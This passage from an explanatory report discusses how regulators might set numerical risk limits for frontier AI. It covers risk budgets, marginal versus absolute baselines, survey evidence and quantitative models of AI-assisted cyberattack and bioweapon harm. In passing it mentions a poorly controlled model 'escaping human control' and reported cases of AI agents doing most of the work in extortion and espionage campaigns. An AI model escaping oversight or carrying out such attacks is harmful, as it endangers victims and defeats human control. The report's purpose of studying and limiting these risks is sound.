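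$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{50 \times 20} \approx 9.5\%$$

Assuming the risks are independent is a simplification. Developers use similar training methods and safeguards, so their models probably share weaknesses. At the extreme, if all 50 models failed in exactly the same years, the total risk would be only 1 in 10,000 a year. But models could also make each other more dangerous, for instance if an attacker combined a model that plans well with one that writes good malicious code. Separate estimates for each model would then be too low.

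A regulator who wanted to hold the total risk from all AI to 1 in 10,000 a year would have to divide it among the models. With equal shares, each of the 50 models would get 1 in 500,000. If developers released another 50, each share would fall to 1 in a million, and a model that passed in January could fail in December without having changed. British officials divided aviation's risk in the same way when they assumed 100 failure conditions per aircraft, but the number of failure conditions doesn't double within a year.

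Giving every model an equal share of the total acceptable risk would also waste much of it on weak models that need little. The regulator could give larger shares to models with more users or greater benefits, and keep some in reserve for newcomers. If a developer withdrew a model that ran only on its own servers, that model's share would become available again. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so an open-weight model would keep its share for as long as people ran copies.

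Setting the limit per developer would stop a company from gaining extra allowance by splitting one product into several models, and would let it choose which of its models use the allowance. The regulator would still have to divide the total among developers. *CENTRY* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single AI system, with a "risk budget" that limits how much each component may contribute to the system's expected harm. *CENTRY* defines risk over a specified time horizon and makes it depend on the conditions in which people use the system, so a model's share would need recalculating whenever its release condition changed.

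### Benefits, costs and uncertainty

The right limit also depends on the model's benefits. If a model would probably cause five deaths a year by helping criminals and prevent 500 by speeding up drug development, a limit of two deaths a year would cause far more deaths than it prevented. A regulator could account for this by setting one fairly high limit for every model, based on typical benefits, or by letting the limit vary with each model's benefits, roughly as the FRONTIER Act does. Varying the limit would be more accurate in principle, but it gives every developer a reason to exaggerate its model's benefits, which are often as hard to estimate as the harms. The people at risk also may not be the ones who benefit. The victim of a cyberattack, for example, may gain nothing from the new drugs.

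Safeguards also have drawbacks. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens will also block some legitimate researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, explains why a ranking of dangers is not enough to set priorities. The experts judged how severe each risk was but were not asked how well any safeguard would work or what it would cost. A moderate risk that is cheap to fix might deserve attention first, while a catastrophic one that no safeguard can reduce might call for restrictions on deployment. Under Britain's two-limit scheme for nuclear plants, the cost of reducing a risk matters only if the risk is below the upper limit.

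Uncertainty about the risk is harder to trade off. Suppose estimates of the harm from a model run from one expected death a year to 100. The regulator can be cautious by comparing the upper estimate with the limit or by lowering the limit, but doing both counts the same uncertainty twice. How cautious the regulator should be depends on whether people would rather risk approving a dangerous model or blocking a safe one.

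Cost-benefit analysis is a common way of combining these considerations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes it as poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. The paper mentions robust decision-making, a method from climate and disaster planning in which analysts test each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success. This would help a regulator avoid a limit that works only if one forecast is right. The method is largely untested for frontier AI, and someone would still have to decide which measures of success matter most.

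### Absolute and marginal risk

Frontier AI companies increasingly assess marginal risk, which is measured against a baseline, instead of total, or absolute, risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider this generally sensible in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Catastrophes are too rare for their absolute probability to be measured well, but testers can compare what people achieve with and without a model. European transport regulators similarly require new systems to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

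The argument is most persuasive when a model's abilities are already cheap and easy to obtain elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts the net added risk of such a model at close to zero. Blocking it would deprive its users of the benefits and protect almost nobody. According to the framework, however, a comparison at release is incomplete because people can later fine-tune an open model in ways that weaken its protections, and most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

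The trouble starts when the baseline moves. Suppose a regulator approves any model that adds no more than 20% to the risk that already exists, and each new model then becomes part of the baseline for the next. After ten releases the risk has grown by a factor of

$$1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$$

although every model passed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the alternative, a fixed baseline such as the technology of 2023, and notes that developers are inconsistent about which kind they use. If the regulator measured every release against the original risk and capped the total at twice that level, the first three models would pass and the fourth would fail, because it would bring the total to 2.07 times the original.

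*Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, adds that a developer can stay within a marginal limit by splitting a large increase in risk into smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the total risk grows by about 10% a month. One commenter replied that an extra developer sometimes adds very little risk. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone and a 10% chance of making it safe enough not to, and the first such AI determines the outcome for everyone. The chance of disaster is then 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three. The arithmetic is right, but the example supports an absolute limit, because the third developer adds less than three percentage points to a risk that no regulator would tolerate.

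Anthropic and OpenAI use a competitor's model as the baseline. As of October 2025, Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit references to this approach in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as well. They write that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers.

A company that lowers its safeguards to match a rival's leaves total risk unchanged only under demanding conditions. For misuse, criminals would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, whatever rivals do. And if one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second one could double that chance. The company would also have to judge the abilities and safeguards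 of its rival's model from outside, when developers can be unsure even about their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 while still unsure whether it had crossed a capability threshold.

A fixed baseline is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe what the world would have been like if AI had stopped in 2023, and the comparison becomes more speculative every year. It could also block a newcomer whose model is no more dangerous than those already available, because earlier developers had used up the allowed risk. It is probably more defensible to set an absolute limit on the risk from AI as a whole and use marginal estimates to work out how much of that limit each model accounts for. Measuring risk in a way that is comparable between developers and also detects this kind of accumulation is still on Ziosi and colleagues' list of open problems.

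### What experts agree on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how specialists would set thresholds. The researchers invited 379 experts, mostly from a network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mainly wealthy countries. In September and October 2024, 166 responded to at least some of the survey's 98 statements, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

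| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 |
| Different harms should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| There should be a lower threshold for broadly acceptable risk | 0.91 |
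| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | -0.67 |

The experts wanted a limit but would not commit to enforcing it automatically. Schuett and colleagues attribute this reluctance mainly to how unreliable current risk estimates are, and the lack of reliable methods was a widespread concern (1.23). Better estimates might therefore increase support for a strict rule.

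The experts were also lukewarm about every method of choosing the risk threshold. Expert opinion scored 0.63, thresholds from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. They were neutral (-0.02) on deriving it from the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. They disagreed most about thresholds based on training compute.

Respondents from the private sector were neutral on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (-0.08), while other experts tended to agree that they should (0.70). The private-sector respondents were also less keen on requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold.

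A public consultation on the OECD's website ran from late July to the start of October 2024 and drew 45 participants. Twelve stressed setting thresholds through expert assessment, and eight through public consultation. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, though some doubted that anyone could determine the probability.

Neither group represents the general public. The consultation was open to anyone, but many participants probably already followed the debate, since the document they cited most often was the paper by Koessler and colleagues, which Schuett co-wrote. The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made them look more popular than they are.

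### How much risk the public accepts

Surveys consistently find that the public wants caution, but the amount of risk people accept depends on the question. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, describes a survey of 933 Australians. Ninety-four percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about one in 30 million per flight. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI for ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

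No single threshold follows from these answers. The 0.5% risk that would remain after the delay is 150,000 times one in 30 million, and it is the risk of a catastrophe, not of one passenger's death. People who support the delay may prefer 0.5% to 5% without finding either acceptable. The aviation standard is also hard to convert into one for AI, which has no equivalent of a flight. Noetel's headline figure of 4,000 depends on such a conversion. Multiplying the roughly 150 deaths on commercial flights each year by 4,000 gives 600,000 expected deaths a year from AI, presumably as an average, since most years would have no catastrophe.

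American polls are less specific about probabilities. In the autumn of 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults (margin of error 2.2 points) for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. The institute reports that 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Taken literally, "proven safe" would mean a risk limit close to zero, but respondents did not have to say what they would give up for it.

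People can have strong opinions on AI without making it a priority. Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

Research on self-driving cars suggests that people may hold AI to a stricter standard than they apply to each other. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews experiments in which people wanted automated cars to be substantially safer than human drivers before accepting them. One reason is that people are more outraged when a machine causes harm. Another is that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver may not seem safer than they are. A regulator could respect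 the first reason as a preference about who should be allowed to cause harm, but the second rests partly on a factual mistake.

Experts believe the risk is far higher than these preferences would allow. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the 272 experts in the study mentioned above put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years at 10% or more, although they disagreed sharply about the worst cases. That is about 2% a year, some 200 times the total limit of 1 in 10,000 used in the example of 50 models. If the experts were even roughly right, a government that adopted such a limit would have to stop or restrict much of frontier development, so it would also be deciding how fast AI advances.

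### Who has the standing to decide

AI companies know the most about their models but also have the clearest conflict of interest. Schuett and colleagues' experts rated the idea that companies alone should set thresholds at -1.43, lower than any other statement. They also worried that companies would play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44). *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that because society has not agreed on a tolerable level of risk, technologists have been free to propose thresholds that nobody can verify.

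The experts did not want governments to decide alone either (-0.42). They favored panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate decision-makers and would have the public consulted. The two proposals are compatible if a panel advises and a regulator decides, and voters and courts could then hold the regulator responsible.

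Public input received only moderate support in the survey (0.66), behind input from AI companies (1.12). Some participants thought that ordinary people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask them how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but it doesn't justify excluding them from deciding how much of that risk to accept in exchange for better medicine. Specialists can explain what each limit would mean in deaths, delays and lost benefits, but an AI researcher's preference about the trade-off has no more authority than anyone else's.

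An elected legislature has the best claim to set the overall limit, since the choice affects everyone it represents and means giving up some benefits for safety. It could let a regulator divide the limit among models and translate it into capability thresholds, with both steps open to outside review. People in other countries would still have no vote on the limit, though they could die in a pandemic or lose money in a cyberattack that a foreign model made possible. The experts supported harmonizing thresholds internationally (1.14), which would give those people some influence if their governments took part in the negotiations.

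## From a test score to an estimate of harm: the case of cyberattacks

Once a legislature has set a limit on risk, someone has to work out which models would exceed it. Analysts have made the most progress on this for cyberattacks. Cybercrime is common enough to study, most of its harm is financial, and testers can measure some hacking skills directly. Researchers have published figures that link such tests to annual losses, but most of the numbers used to make that link are still matters of judgment.

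### Six steps from a scenario to a total

The most detailed method comes from SaferAI, the nonprofit that also scored companies' safety frameworks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the main ways a model could contribute to harm.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
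3. Estimate those quantities for a world without AI, which gives the baseline risk.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, that help with the estimates.
5. Have experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a range for the total harm.

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The researchers' initial categories allow 560 combinations, so they kept a few, preferring plausible attacks that have been common in the past and that AI seemed likely to affect. This makes the work manageable but favors familiar crimes over new ones that AI might make possible.

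The expected harm from a scenario in one year is

$$E = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the cases with and without it:

$$\Delta E = N_{AI}\,P_{AI}\,h_{AI} - N_0\,P_0\,h_0$$

In an invented example, criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $100,000 of damage per success, or $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12%, the annual damage rises to $18 million, so AI has added $8 million.

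An attack usually has several stages, such as getting into a network, extending that access and copying data. If all of them must succeed, *P* is the product of the chances at each stage, given that the earlier ones worked. Six stages that each succeed 80% of the time give an overall chance of 26%. If the hardest stage works only 5% of the time and AI doesn't help with it, the attack can't succeed more than 5% of the time, however good the model is at the other stages. A benchmark that covers only those other stages would then exaggerate the danger.

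Dividing an attack into more stages makes each stage easier to estimate and to match with a test. But this takes more of the experts' time, and analysts may leave out routes that an expert judging the attack as a whole would have allowed for.

### A baseline worked out in full

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and printed one baseline in full. It covers ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a company's files, threaten to publish its data and demand payment. The researchers assumed ten criminal groups of about ten people, each making 200 attempts a year. They put the chance of getting into the network at 60% and the chance of spreading through it at 65%. With the other stages included, an attempt has a 6.4% chance of success. Each success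 costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the baseline is

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}$$

Recovery accounts for $650,000 of that cost. The other $165,000 is the expected ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the researchers assumed an average payment of $550,000. Records of ransom payments are poor, and averages published by security companies, not all for the same year, ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million. Success rates are even harder to find, because attackers don't publish their failures and many victims hide attacks.

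The researchers checked whether the result was plausible by calculating what the criminals would earn, which came to about $2.1 million in ransoms per group each year. If all ransomware criminals earned at the same rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024. This check supports the income figure but provides little evidence about recovery costs, which make up most of the harm.

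Murray and colleagues also tested whether expert review would catch mistakes. They falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and gave all twelve to a reviewer, who objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging for baselines, which a specialist can compare with past attacks. It is less relevant to estimates of what AI adds, because nobody has much experience to compare them with.

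### From benchmark scores to expert estimates

The best evidence of how much AI helps attackers would come from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. But these studies are slow and expensive, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. SaferAI therefore uses benchmarks, which testers can run cheaply on every new model. It looks for benchmarks that are relevant to the attack, that other researchers accept, and that leading models can't yet complete.

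For the cyber scenarios, the team chose Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that people had reported for rewards. Neither covers everything criminals do. For lack of a better test, the team used Cybench's cryptography problems to help estimate how much ransom a victim would pay, but acknowledged that the two might be only loosely related.

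A benchmark score does not correspond to a fixed amount of harm, so SaferAI links the two through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists. Each expert imagines a model that can reliably solve problems up to a certain difficulty and estimates, for example, how often a criminal group with full access to it would get into a company's network. The expert repeats this for about five levels of difficulty. A curve drawn through the answers gives an estimate for any score in between.

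For every estimate, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. They discuss their reasons as a group and then revise their answers separately, so that nobody has to agree with the others. For one scenario, each expert estimates ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, or 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The process can take up to a month of part-time work.

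A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the experts' answers by repeated random sampling. Each run picks an expert, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and calculates the harm. Thousands of runs produce a distribution of possible harm. The value that only 5% of runs exceed can serve as the upper estimate that a regulator compares with the legal limit.

Sampling gives a more realistic upper estimate than multiplying the worst cases. Suppose the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm per success could each be three times higher or lower than the best guess. Multiplying the three highest values gives 27 times the central estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent range for the total is 6.7 times higher or lower. But an expert who overrates AI in general may set all three values too high, so the errors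 aren't fully independent. Drawing every value in a run from the same expert preserves some of the correlation between errors.

The resulting distribution describes uncertainty about average annual harm. It does not show how bad a rare, extreme year could be, and the researchers advise modeling such losses separately. A regulator who also limits the probability of catastrophes would therefore need another estimate for that limit.

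Some researchers measure cost instead of probability. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who looked for the stages that use at least 10% of an attack's resources and estimated how much cheaper AI makes them. This measure of uplift is simpler, but it can't be compared with a limit on harm until someone estimates how many more attacks the savings would cause.

### Nine experts, nine scenarios

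The nine scenarios in the SaferAI study run from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Others include data theft, ransomware attacks on large companies and sabotage of electricity networks. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists. Nine accepted, and they gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to answer as five different specialists. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

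In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated harm was higher when criminals used the best AI available in autumn 2025 than when they used none. The increase was largest for email fraud. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every problem on both benchmarks. AI increased the number of attacks in some scenarios and mainly their success or cost in others.

The estimated harm fell for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall may come from the ranges they gave, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This removed some of the high values and so lowered the average. A regulator could easily mistake the lower average for evidence that the models were harmless.

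In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the humans' by 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities without an upper bound, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Nobody knows whether the same gap would appear in the other eight scenarios. If it did, and the humans were right, the published estimates for those scenarios would be far too low.

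The human experts also disagreed with one another, most of all about the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage. Some thought AI would bring in many new criminals by removing the need for technical skill. Others replied that people stay out of the ransomware business because they lack reputation, contacts and money. Several expected groups with AI to attack more often, while others thought these groups would hold back to avoid the police. The experts also doubted whether a model good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

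These disagreements are mainly about how criminals behave, so better AI benchmarks would settle few of them. Data on how many groups are active, how often they attack and how both change after a new model comes out would be more useful. Some answers were hard to explain. One expert's value with AI was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same value at every level of difficulty.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for comparing risks and finding where better evidence would help most. Their scenarios also assume that attackers can use a model's full capabilities and that defenders don't improve their own methods in response. A legal limit on annual harm would require an estimate of the total risk from cyberattacks, but adding the nine scenarios together would not provide one because each is narrow.

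### Starting from the world's losses

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, take the opposite approach. They start with the worldwide cost of cybercrime, divide it among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much a particular AI model would add to each. Like SaferAI, they multiply the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success.

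Their baseline is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and figures for global cybersecurity spending. The total includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defense, but not stolen intellectual property or damage to reputations. Americans and others reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which is best read as a minimum because many victims never report a crime.

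The researchers then estimated the effect of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, on the assumption that anyone could use it over the internet. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or other access, they assumed a baseline of 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion. They assumed that AI would add 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra attempts would succeed:

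$$80\text{ million} \times 0.20 \times 0.12 \times \$10{,}000 = \$19.2\text{ billion}$$

They repeated this for the other nine kinds of attack and added up the results.

| Kind of attack | Baseline harm per year ($ billion) | Harm added by AI ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | 120 | 26.4 |
| Business email fraud, and ransomware against smaller companies | 140 | 23.25 |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | 150 | 18.0 |
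| Advanced attacks on well-defended organizations or through their suppliers | 60 | 0.24 |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or on a national scale | 30 | 0.01 |
| Total | 500 | 67.9 |

The phishing figure covers only the extra attempts, so it leaves out any improvement in attacks criminals would have made anyway. If those criminals also used the model and their success rate rose from 10% to 12%, phishing would cost $115.2 billion in total. AI would then have added $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. The estimate would include this effect if it subtracted the harm without AI from the harm with it, as the general formula requires.

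The total also depends little on the model's test score. Anterola and colleagues used a test result only for attacks on large companies. The test used a simulated company network, which Mythos Preview took over completely in six of ten attempts. With two completions the estimated total would be $55.9 billion, and with none it would still be $49.9 billion. The total stays high because the assumptions about phishing, fraud and ransomware against smaller companies, which account for 73% of the total, don't change with the score. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a model which fails the test would cause $49.9 billion of harm. A regulator could not use it to find the score at which a model reaches a limit of $1 billion, because even a score of zero gives an estimate about 50 times that limit.

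A test of fraud or phishing could fill part of this gap if experts linked its scores to the number of attacks and their success. Benchmarks also go out of date. The researchers decided against using Cybench, one of SaferAI's two indicators, because leading models already solved about 93% of its tasks.

### What a limit of $1 billion would require

Anterola and colleagues account for how a model is released by multiplying its added harm by a number that represents attackers' exposure to it. They set this number at 1 for public access and 2 for downloadable weights, because people can copy an open model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. If the developer accepts only vetted users, the number ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals to 0.09 for states, which can more easily pose as legitimate customers. The table shows the added harm for three values of the global baseline.

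| Release condition | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
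| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

If the legal limit on added harm were $1 billion a year, the highest permitted exposure would be

$$\frac{\$1\text{ billion}}{\$67.9\text{ billion}} \approx 1.5\%$$

of that under public access. Safeguards would have to prevent the other 98.5%. The answer changes with the baseline. At $100 billion the permitted exposure is about 7.4%, and at $1 trillion it is about 0.7%. Suppose an audit found that a developer's safeguards let through 5%. The added harm would be about $0.7 billion with the lowest baseline and $3.4 billion with the central one, so the same model would pass in one case and fail in the other. Better measurement of cybercrime could therefore decide whether a developer may release a model, even if nobody learned anything new about the model itself.

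The exposure numbers are the researchers' own assumptions, but auditors could measure much of what goes into them. The researchers break exposure down as

$$s = A \times C \times T \times D + L$$

where *A* is the share of attackers who get access, *C* is how much of the model's ability the safeguards leave them, *T* is how much they can use it and *D* is how often monitoring misses them. *L* covers leaks, such as theft of the model. In an invented example, 10% of attackers get access, the model keeps 80% of its usefulness to them, limits on use halve what they can do and monitoring misses a quarter of them. Those four numbers multiply to 1%. With another 0.5% for leaks, exposure is 1.5%, which is almost exactly the maximum. If leaks alone came to 2%, stricter checks on customers could not bring the model under the limit.

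Anterola and colleagues therefore treat 1.5% as a target for auditors to test, and they don't claim that any company has reached it. The table's favorable result for vetted users depends on the assumption that vetting works that well. The researchers also regard their calculation as a guide to setting capability thresholds, and think it should not be used to decide a release without an assessment of the developer's own safeguards.

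### How much weight the figures can bear

Most inputs to the $67.9 billion estimate are the researchers' own assumptions. They chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack to make the baseline add up to $500 billion, so raising one number means lowering another. The large share of harm from phishing and fraud therefore results from how they divided the total. They varied only the global baseline and did not run the random sampling that SaferAI's method calls for, so the interval from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion leaves out uncertainty about the other inputs.

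The calculation leaves out AI's benefits to defenders, who can use it to find flaws, filter messages and respond to attacks. To test how much this matters, the researchers assumed that better defenses cancel part of the harm AI adds through phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against smaller companies. The total would fall to $55.5 billion if defenses cancelled 25% of that harm, $43.1 billion at 50% and $30.7 billion at 75%. Even at 100%, $18.25 billion would remain from the more advanced attacks.

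Other assumptions could make the total too low. The researchers tie the number of extra attacks to the number of existing ones, but a criminal with enough computing power might run many automated attacks at once. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. In the other, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. Two cases can't show how much attacks will increase, but they suggest that the number of skilled people may stop being the main constraint on attacks.

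Anterola and colleagues take their $1 billion limit from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident. Their own figure is an annual total made up mostly of small crimes, so a model that exceeds the limit in their calculation doesn't necessarily meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

The researchers are most confident that public access to a model like Mythos Preview, without further safeguards, would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This conclusion holds even if any one input changes a lot. With the lowest baseline, the added harm is still $13.6 billion, and if defenses also cancelled all the harm AI adds through the simpler crimes, it would be about $3.7 billion. But the researchers have two estimates of how often AI-assisted attacks on large companies would succeed. They used the 60% from the simulated network, while multiplying estimates for each stage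 of an attack gives 8.4%. Combining the lower rate with the other two assumptions would reduce the added harm to about $0.55 billion, below the limit. It would take an unlikely combination of favorable assumptions to bring the harm below the limit, so the conclusion is probably right, though less secure than a figure of 68 times the limit makes it look.

This estimate would be hard to check against crime statistics. An extra $67.9 billion is about 14% of the central baseline, and the baseline could be too high by a factor of five or too low by a factor of two. Murray and colleagues point out that one advantage of numerical predictions is that events can contradict them. If a risk model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and losses stayed flat, analysts would know the model was wrong. A 14% increase would show up only if the same organization measured losses the same way every year, and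 even then analysts would have to separate the effect of AI from other changes in crime.

The figure would also be hard to assign to one developer. It compares a world where criminals have a model like Mythos Preview with one where they have no AI. If two companies offered equally capable models, the method would attribute $67.9 billion to each, although many criminals would need only one.

### Revising the estimate as evidence arrives

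Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to set and update cyber thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked conditions or events, each with a table showing how its probability depends on the ones that lead to it. When analysts learn something about one event, they can use the network to recalculate the probabilities of the others. They can therefore combine benchmark scores, expert opinion and reports of real attacks in one estimate.

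As an invented example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model makes phishing much more effective. A trial gives a positive result for 80% of models that do and for 30% of models that don't. If the result is positive, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = 40\%$$

A second positive result from an independent trial of the same quality would raise it to 64%. If both trials had used the same unrealistic messages, the second result would raise it by much less, and the analyst could include that shared flaw in the network.

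SaferAI's method already uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to combine estimates at the end. To keep the number of questions manageable, Murray and colleagues linked each stage of an attack only to the previous stage and to a benchmark score. An analyst can use their network to calculate the overall chance of success, but not how success at one stage changes the odds at any other. Anterola and colleagues don't use a network and add up the harm from the ten kinds of attack. Because stolen passwords often lead to ransomware, their total may count some harm twice, and they recommend modeling such connections in future.

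Jackson and colleagues show how their approach would work for phishing, but they don't propose a specific number for the threshold. Phishing is a useful choice because it is the largest single item in the $67.9 billion and neither of SaferAI's benchmarks tests for it. A network could help a regulator revise an estimate after each new trial or wave of attacks without waiting for another month-long round with experts.

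It would not supply the missing data, however. Someone would still have to fill in every table. The table for an event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and the table for one with ten causes needs 1,024. Without simplifications like SaferAI's, experts would have to answer far more than the 50 questions in its study.

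## Where no estimate of harm can yet be defended: biology, automated AI research and loss of control

Murray and colleagues designed their six-step method to work for biological weapons and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks. So far they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks, which happen every day and leave records that analysts can count. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that analysts have almost no such records. Automated AI research has no single route to harm, and no loss of control over an AI system has yet had catastrophic results.

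### Biological misuse

Anterola and colleagues found no usable record of how often people attempt sophisticated biological attacks, how often they succeed or how many casualties result. They therefore did not calculate expected harm for these attacks, although they had done so for cyberattacks. Specialists can guess at the numbers, but there are no data to check their guesses against.

The absence of attacks is evidence, as Murray and colleagues point out, because it limits how common they can be. But the limit is loose. If a certain kind of attack has not happened in 50 years, its true rate could still be about 6% a year, because a gap that long would occur about one time in 20 at that rate. If such an attack would kill a million people, a 6% rate means 60,000 expected deaths a year. A rate of one in a million also fits the record, and it means one expected death a year. A legal limit of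 20 expected deaths would fall between these two figures, so we couldn't tell from the record whether the risk exceeds it.

Tests of AI models don't fill the gap because most measure knowledge. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages. The early ones depend largely on information, and the later ones on materials, equipment and practical skill. Leading models now score so high on one widely used set of written questions about the early stages that it no longer distinguishes between them. They score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is meant to test specialists' practical know-how, compared with about 22% for human experts. No widely accepted test covers the last practical stages.

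As with cyberattacks, a stage that AI doesn't help with limits the overall chance of success, so a high score on the early stages may be a poor measure of the danger. But this is reassuring only while the practical stages remain a bottleneck. If there were three independent ways past them, each with a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tried all three would get past about 3% of the time. Anterola and colleagues think some stages do have such alternatives, and that laboratory automation and specialized design software are lowering the practical barriers.

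Researchers have made some progress with structured judgment. Murray and colleagues describe an estimate by Righetti and Halstead of how much more likely an epidemic would become if AI enabled a given additional share of science undergraduates to do the necessary laboratory work. The estimate depends on that share, which researchers still have to measure. In 2024 the research institute RAND compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model and found no significant difference in viability. Because RAND scored whole plans, its results don't show where a model helps.

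Anterola and colleagues can therefore describe a biological threshold but not apply it. It would take effect if, at the cautious end of experts' combined estimates, a model raised an attacker's chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two, with the increase concentrated in the practical stages. Nobody has yet collected those estimates in a form that several companies accept. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act.

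### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

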